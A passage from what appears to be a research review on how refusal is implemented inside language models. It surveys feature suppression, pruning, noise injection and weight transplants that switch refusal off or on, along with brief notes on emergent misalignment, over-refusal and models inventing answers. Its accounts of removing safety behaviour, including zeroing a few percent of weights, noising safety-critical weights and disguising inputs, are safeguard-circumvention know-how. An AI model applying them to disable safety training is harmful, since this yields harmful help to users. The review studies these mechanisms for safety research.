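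A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other active features suppress it. Suppose a safety feature reads from the residual stream along a vector e, and a fiction feature writes along a vector v, with e · v = −0.5. If the fiction feature activates at 4, it lowers the safety feature's input by 2, perhaps enough to keep it inactive. Most tools cover only active features, so they would then miss the safety feature.

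Swain and Dutta first identified features that refusal needs. In Gemma-3-4B, switching off a single feature turned up to 82.5% of refusals into harmful compliance on prompts where that feature was active. They then compared refused requests with reworded versions that the model answered. Across three chat models, 20 of the 30 features they list were less active on the reworded request, and other features suppressed 19 of those 20 more strongly than before.

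To test whether suppression causes compliance, researchers left the request unchanged and amplified the features that suppress a given safety feature. At the strongest setting, the safety feature's activation fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals became compliance. Amplifying random features from the same layers reduced activation by 6% and changed 5% of refusals to compliance.

The experiment shows that the suppressing features can cause compliance, but perhaps not by reducing the safety feature's activation. Amplifying them also strengthens their other effects, some of which could directly increase compliance. A cleaner test would hold the safety feature's activation fixed while amplifying the suppressing features.

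The reverse experiment gives some reason for doubt. When Swain and Dutta restored a single safety feature to its original activation on reworded requests, refusal returned in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). They ran this test on Gemma-2-2B, a base model without safety training, so the figure may differ for chat models.

They infer that refusal needs several features at once, since losing one can end it but restoring one rarely brings it back. Cancellation with a narrow margin would produce the same pattern. Suppose five features each contribute +2 to the gap and the compliance side contributes −9, so the gap is +1. Losing any one feature brings the gap to −1, and the model complies. If a reworded request halves all five, the gap is 5 − 9 = −4, and restoring one raises it only to −3.

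The suppression is a form of gating, as this report uses the term. The opposing contributions combine at the safety feature's input, as they did at the inputs of GPT-2's toxic neurons, and reduce the feature's output. In this case, the gated behavior is refusal rather than toxicity.

Direct contributions alone can be a misleading measure of how features affect refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring suppressed safety features write away from the refusal direction, yet switching them off weakens refusal. Negative activations can't explain this, because a transcoder feature's activation is never below zero. These features probably act through later layers, and a score like signed importance wouldn't detect that effect.

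### Not answering as the default

In the best-known case of features that inhibit a refusal, the model refuses because it lacks knowledge, not because the request is harmful. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Features for "can't answer" produce the default reluctance described earlier, and features for known entities inhibit them when the question is about a person or thing the model knows.

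The arrangement also suggests how some errors arise. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model may recognize a name but lack the fact in question. Recognition alone can inhibit the default refusal, and the model then gives a made-up answer.

The model can also return to the default when it knows the answer. In a follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers told the same model to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when given no role or told to act as a graduate student.

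The known-entity features inhibit the "can't answer" features themselves, so this looks more like gating than cancellation. The steady push toward refusal in the MLP layers that Siu and colleagues studied looks like a similar default for harmful requests, but nobody has shown that the two share a mechanism.

Unlike models that decline by default, Qwen3-1.7B seems to attempt an answer unless a special signal makes it decline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked the model 784 factual questions. It answered 402 wrongly and declined only 147, all about events after its training data ended. Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up, and suggests that this is simply what happens when the model attempts an answer and the fact is missing.

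Pushing the model's internal state along a refusal direction made most of its wrong answers open like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. The rest went back to answering the question. Kazei got the same rate by forcing the opening words without pushing the internal state, so the direction appears to have done little more than change how the answer began.

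## Which parameters refusal depends on

Another part of the thin-suppression argument is that refusal depends on few weights, and that these are different from the weights that supply the model's abilities. Testing this requires a way to find weights that affect refusal and little else.

### Subtracting what everything needs

A model can't refuse without understanding the request and writing a grammatical sentence, so many weights that matter for refusal matter for everything else too. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, therefore scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers. Their main score is

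score = average of | weight × slope of the loss |

which estimates how much zeroing the weight would change the loss. They took the weights with the highest scores on refusals and discarded those that also scored high on the general data. The remainder is the set difference.

Here are four invented weights. The method takes the top three on refusals and discards any that are among the top two on general data:

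| Weight | Change in refusal loss if zeroed | Score on refusals | Score on general data | In the set difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 5 | 0.2 | yes |
| B | +6 | 6 | 7 | no |
| C | −4 | 4 | 0.1 | yes |
| D | +0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | no |

A higher loss means refusals are less likely. Zeroing B would weaken refusal most, but it would also damage the model's other abilities, so the method rightly drops it. Zeroing C makes refusals *more* likely, and the method wrongly selects it only because the score leaves out the sign. If the estimates are additive, zeroing A and C together raises the loss by 1, while zeroing A alone raises it by 5. Because a set found this way can mix weights that support refusal with weights that oppose it, it can't show whether the two sides cancel.

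Wei and colleagues applied the method to two Llama-2 chat models. When they zeroed less than 3% of the smaller model's weights, it answered almost 100% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. When they zeroed the top safety weights without taking the set difference, accuracy fell to about 35%. Three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A drop from 58% to 50% would therefore erase more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

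Removing ranks had much the same effect. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices that each read one direction of the input and write one direction of the output, and the rank is the number of these pieces. Removing about 2.5% of these pieces, chosen to be perpendicular to the ones most important for general ability, ended most refusals. One such edit removed refusal phrases from 71% of answers to plain harmful requests with no loss of accuracy.

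These rates measure how often responses lack refusal phrases, not how often the model complies with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues' ablation of 50 neurons showed that a model can stop using stock refusal phrases and still not help. These rates therefore support the argument's third premise, that few parts are responsible for refusal, better than its fourth, that losing those parts restores harmful compliance.

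Wei and colleagues also zeroed the weights with the lowest scores on refusals. The models became slightly harder to manipulate into harmful answers, whereas zeroing random weights made them less safe. The improvement probably comes from something the score misses, such as the combined effect of many small changes, because a low score marks a weight with little estimated effect on refusal in either direction. Cancellation predicts a similar improvement when the compliance side is ablated, but a compliance weight that strongly opposed refusal would score high and so would not be among those zeroed here.

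### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

Li and Kim tested their superficial safety alignment hypothesis by looking for the safety-critical parts of a model. If safety training teaches a model little more than to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, that choice should need few parts.

Li and Kim first checked whether models lean toward refusing or toward giving a harmful answer before they respond. They recorded a model's internal state on a harmful request alone, on the same request followed by the start of a refusal, and on the request followed by the start of a harmful answer. In safety-trained models, the state for the request alone was closer to the refusal version. In models without safety training, it was closer to the harmful version. Li and Kim acknowledge that this result is necessary for the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A model whose refusals involved most of its weights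 could show the same lean.

They then scored whole neurons and channels instead of single weights, and sorted them by how much pruning them hurt safety and general ability. In Llama-2-7B-chat, about 1.3% of these units affected only safety, 13% only general ability, 71% both and 15% neither. Without the model's default safety instructions, pruning the safety-only units raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18% to 84%. With the instructions, the rate rose only from 3% to 19%. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar difference after deleting the refusal direction from Llama-2 models, so something outside the disabled part can apparently still produce refusals when the model is given safety instructions. In Llama-3-8B, however, pruning raised the rate from 2% to 80% even with the instructions.

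Li and Kim write that safety relies on these units but is not constructed by them. That is a fair description of what pruning can show, since removing a small part of a mechanism can stop the whole from working. The 71% of units that serve both purposes presumably do much of the processing needed to interpret the request. Li and Kim disagree with Wei and colleagues about whether protecting the small set during fine-tuning also protects refusal.

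### Moving refusal from one model to another

Pruning tests whether refusal needs a particular part of a model. To test whether that part is enough to produce refusal, researchers can copy it into a model that lacks refusal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, first did this with activations. They trained Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models to follow instructions, then used DPO to make a safer version of each. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions while writing answers. They then patched the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, from the safer version into the other at every token. This recovered 81% of DPO's improvement on their main safety test in Gemma, 97% in Mistral and all of it in Llama-2. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no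 effect.

Recovery was lower on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, at 71% to 82% when calculated from the scores. Chen and colleagues used a form of training that could only rescale MLP activations, so any effect had to be in the MLPs. The experiment shows that a minority of MLP neurons can account for most of the effect, but it couldn't have shown that attention matters.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, compared the two by transplanting weights. They took two pairs of models, each with one safety-trained model and one unaligned model of the same architecture, and copied either all the MLP weights or all the attention weights into the unaligned one. They tested the hybrids on harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the unaligned one answered, and read every answer themselves. The numbers of refusals were as follows:

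| Safety-trained model | Test | With its MLP weights | With its attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | three sets of 30 requests | 19, 17, 27 | 5, 2, 10 |
| A safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | the same three benchmarks, 30 each | 21, 4, 17 | 5, 0, 0 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | 100 new requests | 61 | 8 |

Transplanting the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting the attention weights in every comparison. However, the MLPs in these architectures contain roughly four to seven times as many weights, so the result doesn't show that refusal is more concentrated in them. A fairer comparison would transplant equal numbers of weights.

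Zong and colleagues chose the 100 new requests so that the safety-trained model refuses all of them. The two hybrids together refuse at most 69. The other refusals must depend on both kinds of weights at once, or on some of the few weights in neither group.

The MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. Of 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe-R1 wrongly refused, the MLP hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2. The effect was much smaller in the second model pair, so it may depend on how the safety-trained model learned to refuse.

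Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of neighboring layers and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that produced the most refusals. The same block, a little before the middle of the network, was chosen first in all six searches, although in one of them no single block produced any refusals and a tie-breaking rule decided the choice.

In five of the searches, adding a block reduced refusals at least once. On one benchmark, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 of 30 requests with six blocks and 19 with all seven. The block that caused the drop differed between benchmarks, which suggests that a block's effect depends on the request and on the blocks already in place, rather than being a fixed push toward compliance. Chance and selection may also contribute, because the search chose blocks using the same requests on which it counted refusals. On the larger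 set, refusals fell only from 64 to 61.

### Weights that are easily disturbed

Zeroing is an unusual thing to happen to a weight. Fine-tuning usually nudges weights instead, and a weight close to zero can be harmless to delete but dangerous to move. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, propose a score for this, the Expected Safety Impact:

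ESI = | σ × slope of S |

Here S is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, as rated by another model, and σ is a typical spread of weight values, used to estimate how far the weight is likely to move. Suppose a weight is 0.001, σ is 0.02 and the slope of S with respect to the weight is 50. Setting the weight to zero would change S by about 0.05, but moving it by σ would change S by about 1. A high score therefore means that moving the weight could affect safety, even if the weight contributes almost nothing to refusal now.

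To test the score, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the highest-ranked 1% of weights. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 chat model, this raised the share of HarmBench requests that drew harmful answers from 15% to 59%. Noise on 1% of weights chosen by earlier scores, including Wei and colleagues', raised it to at most 38%, and noise on random weights left it almost unchanged. A language model judged whether the answers were harmful, so missing refusal phrases alone can't explain the rise. Training the highest-ranked weights can also make a model safer. When only the top 1% of weights in a Llama-3-8B base model were trained on safe examples, its share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 41% to 7%, compared with 35% after training a random 1%.

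In dense models, where every token passes through all the weights, Qi and colleagues found many of the most safety-critical weights in the middle layers, in the MLPs and especially in the attention value matrices, which shape the information that attention copies between positions. In mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Qi and colleagues found that the safety-critical weights in these models shift to the experts in late layers.

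The prominence of attention in dense models may not conflict with the transplant results, because the two studies measure different things. A transplant measures the combined effect of all the changed weights of one kind, while ESI measures how much a small change to each weight matters. Attention weights could be individually sensitive and still account for little of the difference between an unaligned model and a safety-trained one.

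Adding noise to the top 1% also raised the rate of harmful answers in a base model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 55% to 79%. So some of what keeps that model from answering harmful requests must predate safety training. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a smaller Qwen2.5 base model already leaned toward refusal.

### The case against a separate safety part

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that no part of a model serves safety alone. They compared five Llama and Qwen models before and after alignment training and extracted the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight changes that lay in the subspace spanned by those directions.

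Keeping the part of the changes in the subspace preserved more of the effects of both the harmful training and the math training than keeping an equally large part along random directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, keeping that part should have mattered more for the harmful training than for the math. The reverse experiment used training data that was one-fifth harmful. Deleting the part of the changes in the subspace made the models less harmful but also lowered their math scores. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has strong effects along these directions. They got the same results when they replaced the general alignment training with training on safety alone.

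They also compared the weight changes directly and found the largest overlap between those from math training and those from harmful training. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning might have been expected to change the same part of the model, since they have opposite effects on safety. The result is good evidence that the biggest changes in each kind of training aren't specific to safety, though a safety-specific part could still exist among the smaller changes.

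In their final test, Ponkshe and colleagues compare the model's activations and conclude that safety is not linearly separable, which goes further than their evidence. Activations on harmful prompts overlapped with those on math prompts about as much as activations on two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other. But their measure compares the directions in which two sets of activations extend, not where they lie. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 3) and (5, −2), and harmless ones produce (−5, 3) and (−5, −2). Both pairs span the same plane, so their overlap is complete, yet the first coordinate separates them perfectly. Linear probes and the refusal direction depend on this kind of difference.

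This result also conflicts less with that of Wei and colleagues than it appears to, because the two studies tested different things. Wei and colleagues removed parts of a finished model and found some that mattered mostly for refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the changes that fine-tuning made to a model and couldn't separate the harmful changes from the useful ones. A model could have a small set of weights that refusal depends on even if the company that built it had no way to filter fine-tuning by direction.

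Other studies help explain why refusal and general ability are so hard to separate. In Li and Kim's analysis, about seven-eighths of the units that served only safety in Llama-2-7B-chat had served general ability in the pretrained model. This is roughly the rate expected by chance, since about 85% of all units had served general ability. Safety training therefore doesn't seem to have built refusal mainly in spare capacity. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* similarly reports that base models already have neurons in late layers that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, but that these neurons control refusal only after safety training.

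Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness. Giving the shared neurons their activations from helpfulness training made the models less safe, and giving them their activations from safety training made the models less helpful. Safety and helpfulness therefore need different activations from the same neurons, which differs from cancellation between two sets of neurons.

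How much the two overlap may depend on pretraining. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* describes small models trained on two artificial copying tasks, repeating the first symbol of a string and repeating the last. Models that saw both tasks equally often from the start used one shared pathway, while models that began with mostly one task developed largely separate pathways. In the models with separate pathways, ablating one attention block cut accuracy on one task to 2% and left the other at 99%. When both kinds of model were then trained to refuse one task, those with a shared pathway also began to refuse the other task, while the others mostly did not. If large language models behave similarly, refusal may have its own parameters in some models but not in others.

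### Two methods, two different answers

If refusal depended on one definite set of weights, good search methods should agree on it. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for scoring rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one number of a layer's output. Most of the selected rows are on the input side of an MLP, where zeroing a row turns off one neuron. The researchers looked for rows that lower the refusal gap more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones, and penalized rows that are important for ordinary text. They then zeroed the highest-ranked rows to make models refuse more.

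Two of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, trace an output back to the parts that produced it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused 49% of the hateful requests in the test. Zeroing the rows chosen by either method raised its refusal rates on hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%. When the researchers instead zeroed random rows, matching the number in each layer to one method's selection, the model refused only about 27% of each kind.

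Yet the two methods chose mostly different rows. Their top-1% lists shared about 6% to 11% of their rows (a Jaccard index of 3% to 6%), compared with 1% by chance. A third method, which chose the most active rows, gave almost the same list whichever text samples the researchers used. But zeroing those rows *lowered* refusal of hateful requests to 12%, so a method can be consistent and still pick the wrong rows.

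Zeroing a few rows can be enough to make a model refuse, even when many other sets of rows would work too. Suppose a model has 100,000 rows, and on some request 1,000 of them each lower the refusal gap by 0.1, while other parts add 97. The gap is 97 − 100 = −3, so the model answers. Zeroing any 40 of the 1,000 raises the gap to +1, and the model refuses. Two methods that each picked 40 of the 1,000 at random would both succeed, though they would typically have only one or two rows in common. Zeroing 40 rows picked at random from all 100,000 would almost always fail, because on average fewer than one of them would be among the 1,000.

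The same arithmetic applies to losing refusals. If 1,000 rows each raised the gap by 0.1 and the compliance side contributed −97, losing any 40 of those rows would end the refusal. A few weights would then be enough because the margin is narrow, not because the refusal mechanism is small. A complete backup mechanism would make refusals harder to lose. Eswar and colleagues tested only whether zeroing their rows adds refusals, so their results don't show how easily a model would lose them.

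The experiment also comes close to the test for cancellation proposed earlier, including the random control. Zeroing rows that promote compliance made refusal stronger, on a larger scale than in Liu and colleagues' similar result. But the model had answered most of the requests before the change, so the result mainly shows that something holds refusal back when the model complies. The scores also include indirect effects, so the selected rows could have gated refusal by keeping refusal components from activating.

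Some of the effect may be general damage or a general reluctance to answer. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, but on a harder set that resembles harmful requests, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on a math test fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. Also, the rows that promote compliance in this sense are not necessarily the weights that produce the content of a harmful answer.

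### Multiplying harmful requests by zero

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) describe one way small weight changes could produce gating. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the material to perform it on. As in real requests, whether an input is safe depends on the combination. Designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both fine, but designing a bomb isn't. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or an unlearning method to teach the models to output a special empty token for unsafe inputs.

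All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs toward the weights' null space. The null space of a matrix W is the set of inputs x for which Wx = 0, so the layer passes nothing on. For example, a single row of weights W = (2, 3) outputs 2 for a safe input (1, 0) and 3 for an unsafe input (0, 1). If safety training adds (0, −3), the row becomes (2, 0), which still outputs 2 for the safe input but outputs 0 for the unsafe one.

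In this example, the change to the weights exactly cancels the contribution of the original weights on the unsafe input, since 3 − 3 = 0. The finished model contains only the row (2, 0), so the neuron stays inactive and there is no +3 contribution to offset. The opposition between the original weights and the update has produced gating in the finished model.

Two other findings fit this account. After training, the models' outputs became much less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs, as one would expect if the pathway that normally processes those inputs had become mostly inactive. When Jain and colleagues disguised unsafe inputs to get past the training, the inputs produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so the change to the weights had little effect and the models processed the disguised inputs as if they were safe.

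But the artificial setup favors this solution. A single empty token is the same for every unsafe input, so a model can produce it while ignoring almost everything about the request. A chat assistant has to write a fluent refusal and often explains what it is refusing, which requires keeping much of that information. The residual stream also carries the request past any MLP that outputs zero, so later layers could still act on it. Jain and colleagues ran similar analyses on Llama-2 and Llama-3 and also found that safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. But they compared base models with chat models, so the differences could come from any of the chat models' additional training. Separate clusters would also form if the model recognized a harmful request and then overcame a tendency to answer it.

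## Which parameters harmful answers depend on

If a push toward harmful answers opposes refusal, some of the model's weights must produce that push. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer, whereas most searches for safety-critical parameters look for the weights that support refusal. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5, all of which are safety-trained.

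### Keeping the sign

Because chat models rarely write harmful answers, the researchers first disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then multiplied each weight by the slope of the loss on those answers, keeping the sign of the product. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.04 scores −0.02, so setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.02, and the weight counts as supporting harmful answers. A weight of −0.3 with a slope of −0.1 scores +0.03, so setting it to zero lowers the loss by about 0.03, and the weight counts as suppressing harmful answers.

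Orgad and colleagues pruned only weights with strongly negative products. Wei and colleagues' unsigned score would have selected both of these weights. Pruning them together would have lowered the loss by about 0.01, making the harmful answers slightly more likely.

To protect the model's other abilities, they also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions and exempted the most important weights from pruning. They ignored the sign of the scores in this step, since a weight with a large effect on ordinary tasks is worth keeping whatever the direction of that effect. They report that the weights left to prune make up about 0.0005% of a model's total, or roughly 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

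The loss covers the whole answer, from the first word of agreement to the last instruction. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a weight helps produce the harmful content or suppresses a refusal.

### Harmful answers after pruning

The hardest test combined two ways of getting past refusal. The researchers pruned the weights that support refusal, and they also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. These are the average StrongREJECT scores, where 0 means no harmful help and 1 means the most:

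| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection of requests, before pruning | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Same collection, after pruning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Different collection, after pruning | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The first two rows come from 100 requests that the researchers set aside from the collection they used to find the weights. Each "after" score is the lowest from any pruning setting that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most 10 percentage points. The last row uses one fixed setting per model and 150 requests from another collection.

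Llama's score on that second collection was 0.67 before pruning, so pruning removed about half of the harmfulness. In the larger Qwen model, pruning only the selected weights in the first half of the layers left a score of 0.73. If that is close to the unpruned score, the full pruning removed a little over a third of the harmfulness. Reductions of more than 90% are therefore the most favorable case, and the effect on new requests varies a lot between models.

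Pruning these weights did modest damage to other abilities. In the comparison of different abilities, Llama's trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of standard tests from 63% to 58%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost four points on each. Pruning the same number of random weights of matching size in each part of the network changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, so the effect depends on which weights are removed.

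With refusal disabled, some of the pruned models repeated half-formed refusals endlessly, and others repeated a single letter. In a February talk on the work, Orgad (2026) said that the models lost coherence only when a request was harmful, and that the team could not prune refusal completely without ruining the model.

Given that admission, a low harmfulness score in the table may not mean that pruning removed the whole ability. Suppose that refusal contributes +8 to the refusal gap and compliance −6, and that "disabling" refusal leaves +2 of the 8. The gap is then −4, and the model complies. If pruning the harmful side changes compliance's contribution from −6 to −1, the gap becomes +1, which favors refusal again. The harmfulness score would drop to almost nothing even though part of the ability remained. The loops of half-formed refusals fit this explanation, but the strings of repeated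 letters suggest that pruning also damaged the model's ability to write the answer.

### One ability or many?

Orgad and colleagues next pruned weights they had identified using examples of a single kind of harm. They first removed every example that also belonged to the category they planned to test, such as malware that steals personal data when the test category was privacy. Pruning the weights identified from malware examples still reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and other pairs of categories gave similar results. The sets of weights identified from different harms also overlapped more with each other than with a set identified from trivia questions.

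Recognition of harm may be less unified. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction in a model's activations can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This result fits well with the sharing of weights across harms if many of the shared weights suppress refusal, because those weights would oppose something that all the categories have in common.

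To test whether their method would isolate any ability, the researchers also used it to find and prune the weights behind correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions. As factual accuracy fell, the models' ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The researchers conclude that harmful generation is separable in a way that factual knowledge is not, though other abilities might be separable too.

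This is a useful control, but the two abilities differ in breadth. Because harmful answers usually need facts but trivia answers never need harmful content, we would expect removing the parameters for trivia to damage harmful answers more than the reverse. A narrow, harmless ability, such as writing recipes or legal letters, would be a better comparison. If recipe writing were just as easy to remove, we would learn little about safety training from the separation.

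Shared weights might also help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving risky financial advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The abstract published under the study's older title, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, gives this explanation. Pruning weights found from narrow bad advice reduced the wider misbehavior, often even when the advice used for pruning and for fine-tuning came from different subjects, though the pruned models still learned to give the bad advice itself. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers to requests reduced the wider misbehavior only occasionally, and much less. Emergent misalignment and harmful answers to requests therefore seem to depend on largely different weights.

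### What safety training does to the harmful side

Orgad and colleagues pruned models from successive stages of Olmo 3's training to test whether safety training merely hides an ability that pretraining created. If it does, the parameters that harmful answers depend on should look the same before and after safety training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 10 points. For comparison, it includes Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training.

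| Model | Opening supplied | Opening supplied, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, early base model | 47% | not tested |
| Olmo 3, final base model | 78% | not tested |
| Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 98% | 94% |
| Olmo 3 after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90% | 40% |

Pruning works well on every instruction-trained model when refusal is intact, but only from the DPO stage on when refusal is disabled. So pruning mostly made the model refuse more after supervised fine-tuning. By the DPO stage, the harmful answers themselves depended on a small set of weights that could be removed from the model without much damage to its other abilities.

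This order is surprising given Latif and colleagues' results. In the small Olmo 3 model they followed, supervised fine-tuning produced almost all of the drop in unsafe answers, and DPO slightly raised the rate of unsafe answers. Behavior and the organization of harmful abilities seem to change at different stages of training, so a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how its harmful abilities are organized.

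DPO might have this effect because, unlike supervised fine-tuning, it makes rejected answers less likely. If some of those rejected answers were harmful, the training would have acted directly on whatever produces them. Nobody has tested this, and Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment would be needed to tell whether DPO itself or something else about that stage, such as the additional training, is responsible.

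The gap between base and chat models is also less consistent than the Olmo sequence suggests. With the opening supplied, the achievable reduction was 57% for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and 95% for its chat version. In the two Qwen families, the base models did as well as the chat models (97% and 95%, compared with 96% and 94%). Those base models already refused or gave warnings in 40% to 48% of cases, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to refusals in the pretraining data. They disabled refusal only in chat models, so it is unknown whether harmful answers in a Qwen base model depend on a separable set of weights or pruning just strengthened the model's refusals.

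How well pruning can separate harmful answers from general ability also depends on model size, at least in Qwen2.5 chat models. Pruning could not separate them at 1.5 billion parameters, did so at 7 billion only with a considerable loss of general ability, and worked best at 14 and 32 billion. Whether the trend continues in much larger models is unknown.

### Writing it, refusing it, recognizing it

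Orgad and colleagues report that pruning some weights impairs a model's ability to write harmful answers but spares refusal, while pruning others does the reverse. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers cut Llama's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 when the answer's opening was supplied, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests rose from 85% to 99%. Pruning weights that support refusal made refusals rare and left the models able to write harmful answers. When brain injuries produce this pattern, neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation, and it is their standard evidence that two abilities rely on different parts of the brain.

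The analogy is imperfect because a patient can have both abilities or neither, whereas a model usually either refuses a harmful request or complies with it. If a single mechanism decided between the two, damage that tipped it toward refusal would reduce harmful answers, and damage that tipped it toward compliance would reduce refusals. This would look like a double dissociation even though there was only one mechanism. The tests with refusal disabled are therefore better evidence for two mechanisms, though it is uncertain how thoroughly the researchers disabled refusal.

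Recognition and explanation don't compete with harmful answers in this way. The researchers asked models whether a request was harmful, and separately asked them to analyze why. Because pruned models often refused even these questions, the scores after pruning come from runs in which the researchers supplied the opening words:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
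| Harmful requests recognized | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognized | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanation (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

Both abilities survive pruning, with some changes. The pruned Llama model classified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, so pruning had made it more likely to flag requests as harmful as well as less able to give harmful help.

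It makes sense that these abilities would outlast the ability to write harmful answers, because a verdict takes one word and an explanation of why malware is dangerous need not contain working code. The weights that scored highest for the different tasks also barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of at most 3.3%. This low overlap is weak evidence by itself, because the two methods Eswar and colleagues compared chose sets of rows that overlapped about as little, yet both sets had the same effect on refusal.

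The separation is weaker in the other direction. When Orgad and colleagues pruned refusal using Wei and colleagues' method, Qwen's explanations stayed fluent but became absurd. Asked why a request about distributing pirated software was harmful, the model answered that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. For a request about attacking websites, it cited the cost and time involved. Pruning the weights behind explanation raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51 with the opening supplied, so some of those weights probably contribute to refusal. In Llama, the researchers found no way to prune recognition without wrecking the model.

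### The first and fourth premises

The first premise of the thin-suppression argument is that the ability to give harmful help survives safety training. These experiments support it, since every safety-trained model in the study could still write harmful answers once the researchers got past its refusals. But the Olmo results don't fit the usual picture, in which training leaves that ability as it was and adds something on top. Safety training seems to have reorganized the ability without removing it.

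Pruning also did not remove the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples partly restored the pruned models' harmful answers, although a judge found many of these answers useless. For example, when one model was asked for a tool to write fake reviews, it named the tool, described it in a sentence and stopped. By the stricter standards for removal, the pruned models had lost a way of using their knowledge that they could partly relearn.

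The fourth premise is that losing the parts behind refusal restores actual help with harmful requests, rather than only changing the wording of answers. Wei and colleagues had counted missing refusal phrases, which doesn't show whether the answers helped. Orgad and colleagues applied the same pruning method to their three models, with no other intervention, and scored the answers for actual help. The average scores were between 0.66 and 0.69. The premise holds in these models, but not for the 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues ablated in Qwen3-4B.

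Disabling refusal brings back harmful answers because the weights that produce them are intact. When the researchers pruned those weights too, disabling refusal brought back far fewer harmful answers. Pruning also limited the effect of harmless training. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised Llama's harmfulness score to 0.30, but only to 0.04 if the researchers had pruned the harmful-answer weights first. The scores were 0.20 and 0.08 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 0.22 and 0.15 for the larger one. The harmful answers that appear after harmless training therefore seem to come at least partly from the weights this method finds, which fits the earlier inference that such training uncovers an existing ability.

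### When refusals spread

The most direct evidence of opposition is that pruning the weights behind harmful answers also made models refuse more. When models were given the opening of a compliant answer, pruning raised the share of responses containing a refusal or warning from 35% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 46% to 96% in the supervised fine-tuned Olmo 3. In the early Olmo 3 base model, the share fell from 33% to 8%, so pruning these weights doesn't always increase refusals.

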